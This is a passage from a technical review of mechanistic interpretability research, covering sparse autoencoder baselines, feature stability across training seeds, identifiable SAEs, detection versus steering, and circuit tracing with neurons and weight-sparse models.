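$$d = 0.8\,w + 0.6\,t$$

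This direction has length 1 and stays within the limit, but its cosine similarity with the real feature is 0.6. Two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given real direction being within reach of any soft-frozen feature is below 10^-315. But that calculation is about reaching a similarity of 0.8, and a feature can be useful with much less. In Chanin and colleagues' spelling experiment, the feature for "short" had a similarity of only 0.12 with the first-letter direction and still gave the model the letter S. Tightening the limit is a fairer test. With the limit at 0.95, a feature can still get a similarity of about 0.31 with a direction selected in training, and the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68.

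The interpretability score also depends only on when a feature fires, which the SAE learns freely in both decoder baselines. A feature could fire on exactly the right inputs and still write a nearly random direction. So the soft-frozen decoder's high score is weak evidence that random features look interpretable, and better evidence that interpretability scores don't measure the direction a feature writes.

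The frozen encoder is the more relevant control for this score because it randomises the rule for firing. It did much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7, while an ordinary SAE averaged 0.90 and guessing would give 0.5. So the score rejects most features of this kind. The rest are still a concern because some had plausible descriptions, such as words expressing kindness. They are similar to the random directions of 2013, although a threshold and the use of non-activating passages make this test harder to pass.

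Editing has a different weakness, because an edit that did nothing would still score 0.5. The score averages how often the edit changes the intended fact, which would be 0 for such an edit, and how often it leaves other facts alone, which would be 1. In a later layer of Gemma and in Llama 3 8B, the ordinary SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53 and the baselines between 0.48 and 0.52. The similar scores there are weak evidence about random features, because the ordinary SAEs hardly succeeded either.

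Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a judgement of SAEs themselves. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new type of SAE and comparing each score separately. This seems sensible, provided that researchers compare each score with the baseline that randomises what that score measures.

One of their observations leads to a different test, which is to train SAEs from different random starting values and compare their features. After 5% of training, an SAE already explained 80% of the variance, against a final 86%, but most of its directions had barely moved from their starting values. If features end up near where they began, SAEs with different starting values should end up with different features.

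### Do repeated runs find the same features?

Early evidence was encouraging. Bricken and colleagues' Arabic-script feature had a correlation of 0.91 with its closest counterpart in their second transformer, which started from different random weights. They thought such matches suggested that features have some existence beyond individual models. Arabic script is an easy case, though, because any model of this kind needs to recognise it, and its characters are unlike anything else in the data.

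In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared whole dictionaries. They trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia 160M, with the same data in the same order, and changed only the seed. They then paired every feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other to maximize total similarity, once using encoder rows and once using decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

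Only 42% of the 32,768 features were shared. SAEs with 131,072 features on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries and more active features reduced it. With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical run had no match in any of the other eight.

Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.87 out of 1. Its assigned partner in the other run fired on short fragments of words, and their similarity was only about 0.10. Shared features had higher scores on average, but a high interpretability score is still a poor guide to whether the same feature will appear in another run.

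Some apparent agreement between published SAEs may come from a shared starting point. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection began from the same seed. They suspect this is why other researchers had found closely matching features in neighbouring layers.

### Stable and unstable features

An average overlap doesn't show whether every feature is somewhat unreliable or whether some are reliable and others are not. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tested this by training 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 features each. For every feature in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable,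 reappearing in at most 5%. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of runs, more than in Paulo and Belrose's study, but the criterion was looser because it ignored the encoder and didn't require one-to-one pairs.

The unstable features fired less than half as often as the stable ones and tended to track surface details. The word "substring" occurred in 39% of their explanations, compared with 11% for stable features. They also had little effect on the output. Removing a given number of stable features from the reconstruction damaged next-token predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The damage was averaged over ordinary text, so an unstable feature could still matter in the few passages where it fires.

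Unstable features from different runs also lay in similar regions of activation space. Different runs can find the same region without finding the same features. Suppose activations spread evenly over a plane. One SAE might cover the plane with features at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with features at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each feature is 60 degrees from its nearest counterpart, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none of them match. Both sets cover the plane equally well, so only the random start determines which one the SAE learns.

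Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions. They planted 80 features with unrelated directions and 20 that all lay in one plane. Nearly every run recovered the 80, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

In GPT-2, the evidence for this explanation is less clear. By the researchers' measure, the unstable features occupy about 60% as many dimensions as the whole space, compared with 80% for the stable ones. That is more than 450 dimensions, a very large region in which to choose directions freely. The researchers say they have not shown that every unstable feature arises this way.

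The type of SAE makes a large difference, as these results for similar numbers of active features show:

| SAE type | Active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |

TopK SAEs recovered planted features best in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, but here, on GPT-2, they are the least stable between runs. Either their advantage on artificial data doesn't carry over to GPT-2, or agreement between runs doesn't reliably show which SAE has found more of the true features.

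Measuring stability did reveal one failure that interpretability scores can miss. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable features collapsed, although the SAEs could still get high interpretability scores. Stability is therefore a useful addition to the usual tests, and measuring it doesn't require a language-model judge.

### More data and more identifiable SAEs

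More training data makes features more reproducible, but the usual scores barely register the improvement. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens' worth of activations and compared them with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. They used Paulo and Belrose's strict definition of a shared feature. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B:

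| Training tokens | Shared with reference, BatchTopK | Shared with reference, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

Reconstruction was already close to the reference dictionary's at 25 million tokens, and interpretability scores sometimes got worse with more data. Someone who stopped training when the usual scores levelled off would have a dictionary that works about as well as the reference but mostly contains different features.

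This experiment varied the amount of data and didn't compare different seeds. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples, both features have the same index number in their dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the runs began from the same random weights. If they did, an overlap of 2% is even more surprising, and runs with different seeds might agree even less.

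Another approach is to change the SAE so that repeated runs have to agree. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, call an SAE identifiable if independent runs on unlimited data give nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same feature strengths, apart from the order and sign of the features. The condition on strengths is separate because two SAEs can have identical directions and still describe an input differently. Take three directions in a plane:

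$$d_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad d_2 = (0,\ 1), \qquad d_3 = (0.71,\ 0.71)$$

The point (2, 1) can be written as $2d_1 + d_2$ or as $d_1 + 1.41\,d_3$. Both descriptions are exact and use two features, so an SAE that only limits the number of active features does not favor either.

The problem arises because $d_3$ overlaps with the other two directions. Nelson and colleagues prove that the dictionary and the strengths are both nearly unique if the directions active together are close enough to perpendicular, the data is varied enough and the reconstruction error is small. They penalized overlap between directions, allowed negative strengths, and replaced the usual one-step encoder with one that refines its output over several steps.

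On artificial data, the full method worked almost perfectly. Of the features active in either of two runs on a given input, 99.7% were active in both, compared with 11% for ordinary TopK SAEs. On activations from Pythia 160M, the full method reached only 38%, slightly below the 40% for TopK. A simpler version that only allowed negative strengths reached 63%. Since the full method had the lowest reconstruction error, Nelson and colleagues attribute its low percentage to the difficulty of training it. Another possibility is that real activations, unlike the artificial ones, aren't sparse sums of fixed directions.

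### What disagreement between runs implies

Suppose that two runs share 30% of their features and that every feature in both is monosemantic. Nelson and colleagues argue that if a model has one true mechanism and two SAEs find different ones, they can't both be correct. This holds if each dictionary is supposed to be the complete list of the model's units, but two partial lists can contain different features and both be correct.

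The nine runs on Pythia 160M are some evidence against that reading. If every run drew its features from one pool, and each feature was equally easy to find, then with an overlap of 42%, a feature would have a 58% chance of being absent from any other run. It would have a $0.58^8$ chance, or about 1%, of being absent from all eight. Paulo and Belrose found that 35% of features were absent from all eight. So features must differ greatly in how easy they are to find, and the unmatched ones must come either from an enormous pool of rarely found features or from no fixed pool at all, like the arbitrary directions in a plane.

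If the pool is enormous, combining many runs would gradually give a fuller list of the model's features. If the directions are arbitrary, more runs would only add ways of dividing the same region, and the region would be the better unit. Runs might also disagree because one SAE merged concepts that another kept apart, as dictionaries of different sizes do. Features could have single-meaning descriptions in all three cases.

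Disagreement between runs also doesn't make a feature's description false. The feature for country names in court citations fires on what its explanation describes, whether or not another run finds it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space, not a universal list of what the model uses, which is close to the pragmatic view. But because runs disagree, we can't infer that a feature is one of the model's own units just because it has one meaning, unless further evidence singles it out.

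Agreement between runs doesn't prove that a dictionary has found the model's own features. A method that always returned the original neurons would give the same result in every run, but those neurons would still be polysemantic. Feature absorption could be just as repeatable, since the sparsity penalty favours the same kind of gap in a feature's activations each time.

An auditor who trains only one SAE may miss a dangerous concept, because that SAE may have no feature for it when one trained from a different seed might. The clarity of the first SAE's features would not reveal the omission. Training several SAEs takes a lot of compute for a large model, but it is the only direct way to find out how much of a dictionary depends on the seed.

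## Does knowing what a feature responds to show what it does?

A model may not use a dictionary feature, even one that turns up in every training run, because an activation vector can contain information that no later layer uses. Excellent evidence that a feature fires on legal text therefore doesn't show that the model uses the feature to recognise legal text.

### A feature the model does not use

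Imagine a model that writes "shall" instead of "will" whenever the text so far is formal. It has one direction for legal text and another, at right angles, for formal style, and an SAE finds a feature for each. A sample of 1,000 passages might divide like this:

| Kind of passage | Number | Legal feature | Formal feature | Next word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal and formal | 90 | on | on | shall |
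| Legal and informal | 10 | on | off | will |
| Other, formal | 10 | off | on | shall |
| Other, informal | 890 | off | off | will |

The legal feature has perfect specificity and sensitivity. It also predicts the output well, since the model writes "shall" after 90% of the legal passages and about 1% of other passages. Most people would conclude that the model writes "shall" because it has recognised legal text.

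Suppose the next layer reads the activation vector through a set of weights $r$. Removing a feature with strength $f$ and direction $d$ changes what that layer receives by

$$-f\,(r \cdot d)$$

In this model, $r$ points along the direction for formal style, so $r \cdot d$ is zero for the legal feature, and ablating that feature changes nothing, even in a contract. Ablating the formal feature turns "shall" into "will" in all 100 formal passages. The 20 passages that are legal or formal but not both would also reveal the mistake, but someone who read only the legal feature's top examples might never see one.

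Features that respond to the same thing can also do different jobs, as Anthropic's two "green" features did.

### Which evidence supports which claim

*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims about models using a scheme from Judea Pearl's work on causal inference. Its main example is refusal, when a model declines a harmful request. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to comply anyway.

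| Kind of claim | Question | What a "yes" leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do these activations predict whether the model refuses? | Whether the model computes refusal here |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often it refuses? | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether it holds for new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where a jailbreak worked, would a certain change have produced a refusal? | Whether the same change works on other prompts |

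Evidence from one row of the table doesn't support a claim in a lower row. Joshi and colleagues classify even accurate explanations of features as association because they predict when a feature fires, not what would happen if it stopped firing. A high automated interpretability score is therefore not evidence that the model uses the feature. Bricken and colleagues needed separate experiments to show that, such as ablating the Arabic-script feature.

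Interventions can mislead too. Adding a direction to the activations may change the output through a route that the model doesn't normally take. Removing a unit may change nothing because another part of the model can do the same job.

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half used wording that readers could take as stronger than the evidence. "Encodes", for example, can mean that a concept is detectable in the activations or that the model computes with it. The count depends on how one reads such verbs, and they blame the field's unsettled vocabulary more than unreliable findings. They also accept that counterfactual guarantees are exceptionally hard to obtain. For most purposes, then, claims about what a feature does should be backed by interventions and not only by associations.

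### Features as detectors

If researchers mostly check what a feature responds to, features should be best at detecting concepts. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes/no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page. They trained five standard kinds of classifier on activations from Gemma 2 9B, and another classifier on small sets of SAE features. For each task, they picked the classifier that did best on validation data, then tested it on new data.

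The SAE classifier was selected on 14 tasks, and including it as an option slightly lowered average performance. It brought no meaningful gain when training data was scarce, when one answer was much rarer than the other, or when some labels were wrong. It often did worse than ordinary logistic regression when the test data was a different kind of text from the training data.

One of those failures involved a feature that fires on mentions of living rooms. Its AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, was 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French translations. The feature did not fire on the French phrase. By any ordinary standard it had one meaning, but its description left out the words "in English". The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet did fire in several languages, so a researcher could only have learned by testing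 whether the living room feature did too.

In the same year, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported a similar result on a task closer to safety work: detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including requests disguised by jailbreaks that the detector had not seen in training. A linear probe on the activations had an AUC of over 0.999 on the new jailbreaks. Single features from the original SAEs could not fit the training data. Sets of about 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

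The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. Its AUC was lower than that of a probe trained on the original activations, by about 0.002 on familiar kinds of request and 0.048 on the new set, so the reconstruction had lost some of the relevant information. Partly because of these results, the team gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

These experiments mainly test whether SAEs are useful, and they provide much less evidence about monosemanticity. A linear probe is trained on labelled examples and can use whatever direction separates them. If "harmful intent" is a mixture of many of the model's concepts, a dictionary of perfectly monosemantic features could still perform worse than the probe. Smith and colleagues list this among several possible explanations, and they ended up unsure whether even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe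 on unfamiliar data. The experiment also relied on a hunch that classifiers built from a few clear concepts generalise better, which might be false however one finds the concepts. The reconstruction result is more relevant to the standard that Bricken and colleagues set, because it is a failure of coverage.

Both teams found features useful for debugging datasets. Smith and colleagues noticed that a feature for question marks separated their harmful requests from their harmless ones, because only the harmless set contained questions. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature for ungrammatical text that often didn't match the labels in a well-known dataset of grammaticality judgements. When they had three language models vote on 1,000 of its sentences, the vote differed from the label in 25% of cases. They found the same errors using logistic regression, so an SAE wasn't strictly necessary.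 Still, single meanings should help most in this kind of work, because the person doesn't know beforehand what to look for.

### Features as controls

Steering means changing a model's activations to push its output towards a concept. Unlike detection, it tests what a unit does. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured both detection and steering for the same concepts, taken from the published labels of SAE features for two sizes of Gemma 2. A language-model judge gave each steered response three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes it zero.

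| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The difference-in-means method subtracts the average activation for text without the concept from the average for text with it. Choosing SAE features with labelled examples made them much better at detecting concepts but slightly worse at steering. The linear probe was nearly the best detector but steered worse than the SAE features, so the gap between response and effect is not peculiar to SAEs.

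Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, offer an explanation based on two scores for each feature. Both scores use the tokens that the feature's direction promotes most when projected directly onto the model's vocabulary. The input score is the share of the feature's strongest activations that fall on those tokens. The output score measures how much turning the feature up increases the model's likelihood of writing them after a neutral opening ("In my experience,"). Few features scored high on both. In Gemma 2, features with high input scores were mostly in the early layers, and those with high output scores were mostly in the late ones.

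One early feature, which fires on the word "primary", has an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Moderate steering with it did not add the concept to the text, and strong steering made the model repeat the word "school". A late feature that promotes "hair" had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

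The "primary" feature still seems to have a sensible causal role. If the model's later layers used the feature as evidence that the current word is "primary", the model would write "school" next. What the feature responds to therefore describes its role quite well. It is a mistake to expect a feature that detects a word to make the model say that word.

When Arad and colleagues discarded features with low output scores, the AxBench score rose from 0.29 to 0.55 at one layer of the larger Gemma and from 0.39 to 0.47 at another. The two- to threefold improvement they report is relative to the scores Wu and colleagues had published, 0.19 and 0.14. Their unfiltered features already scored higher than those, so selection accounts for only part of the reported gain.

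Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison of interpretability with steering in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* They trained 90 SAEs on three models and found a rank correlation of 0.30 between an SAE's automated interpretability score and its steering score. On their measure, this means that the SAE with the higher interpretability score in a random pair is also better at steering about 65% of the time. The relationship was strongest in the sparsest SAEs (0.54 at an L0 of about 50) and unreliable in the densest. When the team kept only features that had a large effect on the model's next-token predictions, the correlation fell to about zero. Automated scores are only a rough proxy for monosemanticity, but the result suggests that a good description of when features fire is a weak guide to how well they steer.

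In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) found a closer connection. They measured how well each feature's activity predicted the tags, such as "baseball", that users had attached to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, and used the results to label the features. On several forums, steering with the 50 best matches did about as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters, but not as well as prompting. They selected features partly by Arad and colleagues' output score, but leaving it out made only a modest difference. Labels based only on what the features responded to therefore predicted their effects surprisingly well.

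Topics may be an easy case. A passage about baseball usually stays on baseball, so promoting a topic just after detecting it helps a model predict what follows. Promoting the word "primary" just after detecting it would seldom help, because the word is seldom repeated immediately. Jørgensen and Hansen also chose the best matches and tuned the steering strength separately for each, so a typical feature would probably do worse. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that picking the features most correlated with a behaviour is not the best way to steer, and that adding related features produced by feature splitting can help. That makes sense if splitting leaves each feature with only part of the concept's effect.

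### Circuits made of neurons

Steering shows what a unit can do under a strong push. Circuit tracing is an attempt to find which units produced a particular output and how they are connected. Anthropic's researchers used it with notable success in 2025, for example to explain how Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks. They also traced how a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found separate groups of features for steps such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They used cross-layer transcoders, relatives of SAEs that learn to reproduce a layer's computation instead of its activations.

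In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) questioned whether this work needs a learned dictionary. Neurons had looked like poor units in earlier comparisons, but those comparisons often measured a layer's output after a further matrix had mixed the neurons together, and the mixed coordinates are not a privileged basis. Arora and colleagues measured the neurons themselves and used a better method for estimating how much each one contributes to an output.

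One study tested circuits in Llama 3.1 8B on sentences where a verb has to agree with its subject, such as "The athlete that the managers like". If a circuit is good, the model should still choose the right verb form when we hold every unit outside the circuit at its average activity, and should lose that ability when we do the same to the units inside it. A circuit of about 200 neurons came close to perfect on both checks, and circuits made of SAE features needed roughly as many units.

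The team then repeated the Dallas example. Tracing produced 257 neurons, and the researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups that matched the steps Anthropic had found in a different model with different units. Adjusting any group except the one for "state" changed the model's top answer. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for instance, the model named the capitals of other states. For most of a set of 50 such questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

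This shows that a circuit of neurons can be small, but not that each of its neurons has a single meaning. The researchers selected the 23 neurons by hand, and they acknowledge that a fairly complete circuit still has too many neurons to interpret easily. Some of the descriptions also fit loosely. The "Dallas" group includes a neuron that responds mainly to Houston, and the "say Austin" group includes one described as responding to words ending in "un". Few people could guess the second neuron's role from that description, but its place in the circuit and the effect of steering its group make the role fairly clear.

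### Sparse weights and parts of weights

OpenAI researchers changed the model instead of the units used to analyze it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small transformers with most of their weights fixed at zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron had only a few connections, which discouraged the model from spreading a concept over many neurons. On 20 simple Python tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

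One task is to end a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron is active on either kind of opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark.

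A circuit for nested lists allowed a more impressive test. The model has to close a nested list with two brackets and a flat one with a single bracket. It distinguishes them by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. If two brackets each contribute a signal of 1, the average is 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100. Gao and colleagues therefore expected the model to mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and the complete model did. Correctly predicting a new error is much better evidence of understanding than a high score for any single unit.

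Only some of the nodes in the quotation-mark circuit were exactly monosemantic over the full range of training text. The researchers interpreted just three tasks by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. Weight-sparse models are very inefficient to train and are unlikely to match the best ordinary models. Gao and colleagues have tried linking a sparse model to an existing dense one to help explain the dense model, but those results are preliminary.

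A further possibility is to divide up a model's parameters instead of its activations. In parameter decomposition, researchers write the weights as a sum of simpler parts,

$$W = P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_m$$

and look for parts such that, on any given input, most of them can be removed without changing the output. This reverses the order of work with an SAE. An SAE yields units that are active on certain inputs, and researchers then have to find out whether the model uses them. Parameter decomposition selects units by the effect of removing them, and researchers then have to find out which inputs call for each one. It would have no reason to produce a unit like the unused legal feature, but nothing in the method guarantees that a part will have a short description.

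### Can units with several meanings explain one behaviour?

A weight between two neurons with five meanings each could stand for 25 links, but most of those meanings never arise within one task. The neuron in Bricken and colleagues' model that fires on citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean has only one relevant meaning when the text is entirely Korean. If the neuron it feeds also has one relevant meaning there, only one possible link remains. Someone could then use both neurons to explain, without ambiguity, how the model continues a Korean sentence.

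So a set of polysemantic units can explain one behaviour intelligibly, as long as we state which inputs the explanation covers. The quotation-mark circuit is nearly a real example.

The explanation stops working outside those inputs. If a Korean article contains academic citations, the neuron's activity is ambiguous again. Turning the neuron down to reduce the amount of Korean would probably also disturb how the model handles citations and HTTP requests. A researcher who moved on to another behaviour would have to work out again what each neuron means there.

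This matters little to someone debugging a known fault, who can collect the relevant inputs and test the circuit on them. An auditor looking for unknown kinds of dangerous behaviour has no such inputs, so they need units whose meanings hold in text nobody has checked.
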